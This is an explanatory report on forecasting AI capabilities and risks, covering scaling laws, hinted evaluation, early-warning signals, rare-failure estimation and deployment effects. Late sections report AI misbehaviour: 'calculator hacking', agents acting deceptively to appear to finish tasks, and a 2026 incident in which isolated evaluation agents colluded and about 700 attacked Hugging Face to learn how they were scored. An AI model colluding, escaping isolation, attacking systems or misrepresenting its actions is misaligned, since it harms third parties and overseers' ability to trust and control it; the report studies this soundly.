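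Forecasters also need to know which kind of jump they are facing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of scoring rule, prompt and subset of questions, and whether a mechanism inside the model accounts for it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds comparisons across model sizes and seeds. These checks work best with models from both sides of the jump. Before the jump, a model that scores zero on a 50-step task might get 90% of the steps right or none of them, and testers can tell which only by scoring the individual steps.

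## Forecasting an ability before small models show it

Forecasters usually predict a large model's score by extending the trend from smaller ones. On a hard task, the smaller models may all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which actually scored 12%.

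More careful fitting would not have helped, because two scores near zero fit a curve that rises sharply at the next model size about as well as one that stays flat through another thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI avoided this problem in its GPT-4 forecasts by leaving out the hardest programming problems, but people worried about jumps mostly care about tasks that current models cannot do.

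### Scores that follow no trend

Forecasts can fail even when small models score well above zero. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores change as pretraining loss falls. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28, most of which were widely used benchmarks, got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

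The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. For the same models and test scores, the RedPajama models seemed to score better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to score better when it was measured on computer code.

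Small differences in the test mattered too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used different models and a different number of answer options.

The 39% figure depends on the tasks and the range of models studied, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make these laws more reliable. For now, they advise researchers to check that a trend exists for their own task and set-up before relying on it.

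### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Much of the difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores comes from the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated. A language model gives each option a probability. Testers divide the correct option's probability by the total for all the options on offer, and mark the model right if the correct option has the largest share.

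Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model picks the correct one. If it puts nearly all of the 60% on one wrong option, it picks that option instead. A forecaster could therefore predict the probability of the correct option perfectly and still get the score wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total probability of the answer options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation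 that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Switching to the smoother Brier score did not restore the link, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another may change the model's answer or leave it the same, and these effects don't cancel out.

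Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability that a model assigns to every wrong option on every question. They were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But among questions with the same probability for the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether anyone can extrapolate it accurately.

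### From compute to loss to score

Many researchers forecast in two steps. They first use a scaling law to estimate the planned model's pretraining loss from its compute. Then they use existing models to estimate how well a model with that loss would perform the task. The second step can use models of many sizes because, as Du and colleagues found, models trained on the same text to the same loss perform about equally well.

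Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how widely this holds, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For each one they compared the loss on ordinary text with the test loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^k + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on a given body of text can reach on the ordinary text, and E₂ is the lowest they can reach on the test. K and k are fitted constants.

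Changing the training text shifted this curve substantially, but changing the model's size, the way it splits text into tokens or its training settings made little or no difference. Even replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with the very different Mamba design hardly moved the curve. Two models that learn from the same text and reach a similar loss should therefore have closely matched test losses, however they were built. A developer can use small models, which take little compute to train, for the second step, but has to fit the curve again after changing the training text.

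However, equal test losses are weaker evidence than equal scores. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on that test followed the formula as well as it did on others. The two-step route therefore works well until the forecaster has to convert a loss into a score, the step that Schaeffer and colleagues found unreliable.

Sometimes a developer can't learn from its own models how loss converts to score. The Delphi models are a published series of language models, trained in the same way with increasing amounts of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that these models all scored at chance, so an earlier forecast for the largest of them took the conversion from other developers' models. Findings by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this is risky unless the other models learned from similar text.

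### Finding a signal in weak models

A model may score zero only because the testers made too few attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt each question until they succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If a model first succeeds on attempt 20,000, its estimated success rate is 0.005%. An ordinary test would record this as zero, but it is a usable data point on a logarithmic scale.

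The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the success rate of the largest. For many questions, the success rate rose with the number of parameters N as e^(−c/N^a), the same kind of curve that Yue and colleagues derived for tasks requiring many correct tokens in a row. The researchers fitted the curve to each question separately because easy questions level off while hard ones have barely begun to improve. For the hardest questions, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

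| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's summary gives the error of 0.05%, but the other results suggest that such accuracy was partly luck. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, as the largest model used about two and a half times as much compute as the next largest. Even so, three of the four forecasts were within 3%, and researchers had cited the emoji task as an example of emergence.

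Repeated sampling requires a way to check answers automatically, and a lot of compute when success is rare. It is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

A more serious problem is that some abilities improve at an accelerating rate as models grow. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the models improved faster with size than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have predicted the ability later than it appeared. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The researchers proved that if each step of a task with many steps follows the formula, progress on the whole task should eventually slow down because of the hardest step. They suggest that a larger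 model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. This explanation fitted the scores, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

#### Using other people's models

Researchers can also gather more data points by combining many model families. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any new models. Three weighted combinations of the eight scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The most important, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself.

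Training compute predicts ability poorly across model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute than others. But within a family, the combined scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore put all the models on a common scale and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its combined scores.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The forecasts were accurate even though the weaker models did poorly, and much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published the fitted curves as predictions for future models. By September they had tested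 these predictions on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions were still accurate.

This success depended partly on timing. The weaker models in the study often scored slightly above chance already, and dozens of them provided enough points to show where the rise began. If every public model scores zero, adding more does not help.

Ruan and colleagues also used curves fitted only to weaker models to forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. But they placed GPT-4 on those curves using its own scores on simpler tests, so someone planning a model that doesn't exist yet would have to forecast those scores first. The method works best soon after a release, for estimating what else a model can probably do given its standard benchmark results.

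#### Bringing an ability forward

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can bring out an ability in a model that fails when it sees only a few examples in its prompt. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and that using more task data moved it further.

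"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" reports that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. The study fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data, fitted an "emergence law" to this shift, and extrapolated back to a model that gets only a few examples. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In some cases, the method predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute.

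A factor of four is useful to a developer about to start a somewhat larger run, but it is far less than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's programming forecasts. The method also needs training data for the task. If the ability is dangerous, collecting that data and training models on it could create some of the danger the forecast is meant to anticipate.

### Forecasting with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University found a way to make tasks easier without retraining the models. They gave models part of the answer as a hint, which can let a small model solve a problem it can't solve alone. By varying the size of the hint, they turned one hard benchmark into a series of easier ones. They then worked out how much training compute a hint is equivalent to.

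The experiments used three kinds of hint, and a number H sets the strength of each. When H is zero, the model gets the original problem with no hint.

- **Truncation.** The model sees the first part of a worked solution. H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking.** The model sees the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Both models score every possible next token, and the program adds H times the teacher's scores to those of the model under test.

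For the first two, the researchers reworded solutions where necessary so that they did not reveal the final answer.

Scores rose smoothly as hints got stronger, even for models that scored near zero without hints. On GSM8K without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero until training compute reached 10^22 FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level.

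#### The joint formula

A stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers described both with one formula:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = uC + vH + w

C is the logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters for model families where the researchers used size. A is the curve's upper limit and L is its lower limit. F is a floor, the score of models too weak to have begun improving. The constants u, v and w set the curve's position and how quickly scores rise with scale and with hints.

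The ratio v/u converts a hint into the equivalent change in C. If the ratio were 4, a hint of 0.5 would have the same effect as raising C by two units, which is a hundredfold increase in compute because C is a base-10 logarithm.

To make a forecast, the researchers test each small model at many hint levels and fit the formula's six constants to all the results together. They then set C to the value for the planned model and H to zero. Even if the small models never succeed without hints, their results with hints show how quickly scores rise with scale.

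#### How well it worked

The largest Delphi model was trained with 10^23 FLOP and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 percentage points using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP.

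This forecast used logit mixing, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and the full solution in the teacher's prompt. The researchers repeated it with nine cut-offs for the largest model in the fit. The error averaged 3.3 points and was largest, at 6.6 points, when the fitted models had at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

Masking and truncation are easier to use because they don't need a teacher. But weak models made poor use of these hints. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, the masking forecasts were much too low and the truncation forecasts much too high. The average of the two did well, but the errors may not cancel out on another task.

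The researchers also tested four families of finished models on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Across all families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The average of masking and truncation was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary forecast was off by 88 points, while that average was off by 3.

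The main comparison leaves out model families in which every model scored zero on the original benchmark. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring how accurately the method forecasts a rise, but the comparison then provides little evidence about false alarms. These matter to a forecaster who sees only small models at zero and doesn't know whether the next one will succeed.

#### Seeds and solutions

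Random variation between training runs strongly affected the forecasts. For most compute budgets, the researchers trained three Delphi models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. With only one seed per budget, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Most developers do not publish repeated runs, so outsiders can rarely average scores this way. A developer could do so with relatively little extra compute, since only the small models need repeated runs.

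The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem. These exist for school mathematics, and the researchers could produce them for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, but they will be harder to obtain for problems at the limits of human knowledge. A suitable teacher can also be hard to find. When van Adrichem and colleagues chose a larger model from the same family to be the teacher, its answers sometimes mentioned the hint and the forecasts were poor.

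For tasks that take an agent many steps, they propose replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. This could be valuable in security tests. They estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at AISI's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so repeating it until a weak model succeeds would be very expensive. They have not yet tried hints on such tasks.

Hints reduced the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. On AIME, where seven models had success rates between 0.06% and 0.81%, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without one. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the correct ranking was unclear, because ranking the models by average success gave almost no agreement with ranking them by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts. When success rates are near zero, which model is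 more able may depend on whether a user can try many times.

### Warning signs during a training run

A developer can also make or revise a forecast after the large training run has started. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the published records of 144 training runs to learn how scores on 66 tasks tend to develop. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicts the scores over the rest.

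NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an ordinary S-shaped law, even though the researchers gave the S-shaped law the advantage of using the true future loss. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%. About 90% of the improvement came from learning how scores change over time without assuming a particular curve, and the rest from using the loss on each token instead of the average.

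These figures are less impressive than they look because scores on many of the tasks varied little. On ten well-known benchmarks, always predicting the average score from the training data was off by only 2 to 9 points. The tasks also all involved classification, where a model chooses among set answers. The average error on such tasks is little guide to whether NeuNeu would predict a sudden jump in an ability like writing a working exploit.

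A mechanism forming inside the model may be a clearer warning sign than the model's scores. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on induction heads. Howe used the formation of their precursor, the head that marks each token with the one before it, as the warning sign.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm preceded it in every run, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time until the ability appeared. The alarm also predicted almost perfectly which runs would develop the ability sooner.

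An alarm that went off when the training loss fell below a chosen level ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. An early-warning method can therefore correlate very closely with when an ability appears and still give no useful warning.

#### Forecast intervals and blind tests

Howe used half of the runs to set the forecast interval, which was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The ability appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then fixed the rule, published it and trained new models to test it. In one test, with wider models and less repetition in the language, the ability appeared within the interval in 10 of 10 runs. In the other, with a new language, it did so in 9 of 10.

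The number of steps between the alarm and the ability depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap became 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of text per update had a similar effect. The precursor's timing was much more stable as a proportion of the time the ability took to appear, with a median of 84% over 80 runs.

Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs of another blind test, at a learning rate that Howe had not used before. Nobody has shown that it applies to large models, but if it did, the alarm would come about nine days before an ability that appeared two months into training.

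#### The trap language

A good alarm must also not go off when the ability will not develop. Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off for these models in the original language, but this was an easy test because the precursor had no other use in that language.

Howe then tried to trigger false alarms with a new language in which the previous token helped determine the next one. This made the precursor useful whether or not a model learned induction. Howe used this language to train ten models that could not develop induction, and the simple alarm went off in all ten.

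A stricter alarm, which required the precursor and a slight improvement in copying repeated text to appear at the same check, gave no false warnings in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where induction could develop, the alarm went off a median of 1,900 steps before it did, and the order of the alarms across runs exactly matched the order in which induction developed. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the slight improvement in copying also triggered early false alarms in two of those ten runs.

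Other alarms failed in Howe's experiments on grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to solving new problems. One gave 34,200 steps of warning in its first evaluation, but a new test showed that it mostly detected a change Howe had made to the training. Another gave few false alarms under the usual training method but missed the jump when the method changed. This is a serious weakness for monitoring frontier models, because developers often change their training methods.

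The precursor also formed before induction in published models from three families. In one OLMo-2 model, it was present after a billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent. But the developers had published only one run for each set of training conditions, so these models could not be used to test whether the alarm predicts when induction will appear in an individual run.

Howe's experiments cover one language-model ability in very small models, and researchers already understood how that ability works. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Frontier developers also train only one copy of their largest model and have no matching set of models in which the ability cannot form. They could make such a set at a smaller scale by removing the relevant data, but they would need to know which data the ability depends on.

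### Naming the ability first

All these methods require someone to name an ability in advance and provide a test for it. Repeated sampling is useless without a way to recognise success, and hints come from solutions to particular problems. Howe knew which circuit to watch only because earlier researchers had explained induction. NeuNeu comes closest to an exception, since it made good forecasts for 13 tasks that were not in its training data, but it still needed each model's early scores on those tasks.

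Forecasts of unwanted behaviour have the same requirement. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether fine-tuning on a given dataset will cause a particular failure. Each forecaster receives a definition of the failure, ten sample test questions, a preview of the data and a description of the model.

Forecasts therefore don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. For example, Ganguli and colleagues asked a language model to predict reoffending, an idea they would not have got from a curve fitted to arithmetic or programming scores.

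## From behaviour in tests to behaviour in deployment

A model's risks can jump after its release, even if its parameters never change. Once millions of people use it, failures too rare to appear in testing begin to occur. Users also give the model better tools and more compute, and have many copies of it work together.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million, on average. If queries are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one such answer in a given number of queries.

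| Queries | Expected instances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million queries, a test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. Yet 100 million real queries would produce about ten instances, though that count doesn't measure how much harm they would do. Even if 100,000 test queries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000, which would allow about 3,000 failures in 100 million queries.

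Testers can learn more from the same queries by asking each one many times. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for each test query and convert it into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

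A higher p gives a higher s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The riskiest of n queries then has a score of roughly

s(n) = c + d × ln n

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the result, s, back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−s)).

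For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10^-6 for the riskiest query in 100 and 10^-4 for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then elicit a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A forecaster can also combine the probabilities for all the queries to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer, which can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit one.

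To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very large misses must have raised its average. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

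Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other wordings that convey the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for ordinary use, with 100,000 different standing instructions for an assistant and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 where no instruction in the test sample had pushed that probability above 50%.

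#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability from whole answers normally takes thousands of samples per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cut this number by a factor of 10 to 20. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, and sample answers from that version instead. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

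weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The sum of the harmful answers' weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

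The brute-force results show how misleading it can be to test only one answer per query. Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Phi-4, another small model, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models. It also relies on another model to classify answers as harmful or harmless. Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

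### Whether real queries resemble the test

A serious weakness of all these estimates is that they assume real queries will resemble the sampled ones. Like forecasts of abilities, they also assume that someone has already identified the behaviour. Jones and colleagues did not study the effect of a change in the mix of queries, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications. They also tested increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any they tested.

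Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but those were mostly rewordings of requests already in the sample, so the test was easier than real deployment.

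Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated random prompts from the vocabulary of a separate model and estimated how often they triggered faults such as extremely long answers. They searched in stages, concentrating on the worst prompts found so far, and multiplied the probabilities of the stages, so four one-in-ten stages give a probability of one in 10,000. The estimates varied substantially with the model used to generate prompts, so they recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions and warn against treating them as deployment rates.

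#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the sample more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Replaying real conversations also made it harder for the model to recognise a test and behave differently. A detector identified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

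For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the simulation's forecasts before looking at the rates of misbehaviour in real use. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the live system. They calculate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

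Calculator hacking is also a partial exception to the rule that someone must name the behaviour first. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But it was fairly common, and they expected their search to detect only new behaviours that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Tail estimates can cover failures this rare if someone has named them, but neither they nor open-ended searches are much help with a failure that is both rare and unnamed.

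### Better tools and more compute after release

A test measures what a model can do with certain tools and a certain amount of compute per answer, and users may later give it more of both. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how the token limit affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed the simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

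Almost anyone who can pay for these gains can get them. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59% and took no particular technical skill. More compute helps most where a model can check its own work. On a set of health questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

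Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that tests with a fixed limit can increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, can matter as much as the model's compute. It gives the model tools, manages its memory and organises its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 when attempts spoiled by a software defect counted as failures. One scaffold had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the most capable models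 would depend less on their scaffolds.

Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *How good is your harness?* found that on another benchmark, made up of command-line tasks, choosing the best scaffold improved scores about as much as choosing the best model.

Forecasters can't add a standard allowance for such gains, because they vary so much between models and tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models and found that changing the scaffold sometimes cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100, which they estimate is equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress in efficiency. But on one benchmark, the same change helped some models and made others worse.

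A later model may also improve an earlier one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by stronger models raised a fixed model's score by 0.31 on one platform, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds the model built for itself. Pre-release tests cannot include scaffolds from stronger models that do not exist yet.

### Groups of agents

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both.

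With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of the cases that was 59 percentage points smaller than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's result on one task would have reliably predicted its team's result on the other.

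Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, tested the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in how often agents tested the program, found harmful results and tried to fix them accounted for 84% of the gap across models, although the link was weaker for the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The researchers studied only Claude models and deliberately chose tasks with conflicting goals, so the gaps do not measure how often such teams fail in everyday work.

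A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Researchers had foreseen some of the behaviours involved. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 report that listed collusion among the ways groups of agents can fail. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them.

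The form and scale of the attack were much less expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, first assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers to their tasks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra reports being wrong about the number of agents, their willingness to put their own tasks at risk for the group, and their main aim, which was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Cotra made these assumptions after the attack was public, so knowing that it had happened was not enough to guess its form and scale.

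Tail estimates would have predicted this attack poorly even if someone had identified the behaviour in advance. They treat each query as independent, but when agents communicate, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. A failure that is rare in isolated agents may then occur in many of them at once.

Forecasts that start from a model's public release can also come too late. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Developers therefore need to forecast how agents will behave together before running large numbers of them, including internally.

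## Measuring capability trends and detecting breaks in them

To tell whether a new model is a jump in capability or continues the existing trend, analysts have to compare it with models from earlier years. Few benchmarks allow this for long, because tests that suited the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, and most earlier models would have scored near zero on the tests that distinguish between today's. Claims that AI progress has sped up therefore rest mostly on two measures that cover a longer span, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon.

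### Two scales for comparing models

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Its core is a logistic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

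A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. This lets analysts compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an early model scores 27% on an old benchmark and a middle one 88%, which puts the middle model three units ahead. On a newer benchmark, the middle model scores 27% and a recent one 50%. The recent model is then one unit ahead of the middle one and four ahead of the early one.

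The units of Epoch AI's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and only the gaps between models can be informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposed using these gaps to detect sudden accelerations, including any that result from AI doing AI research.

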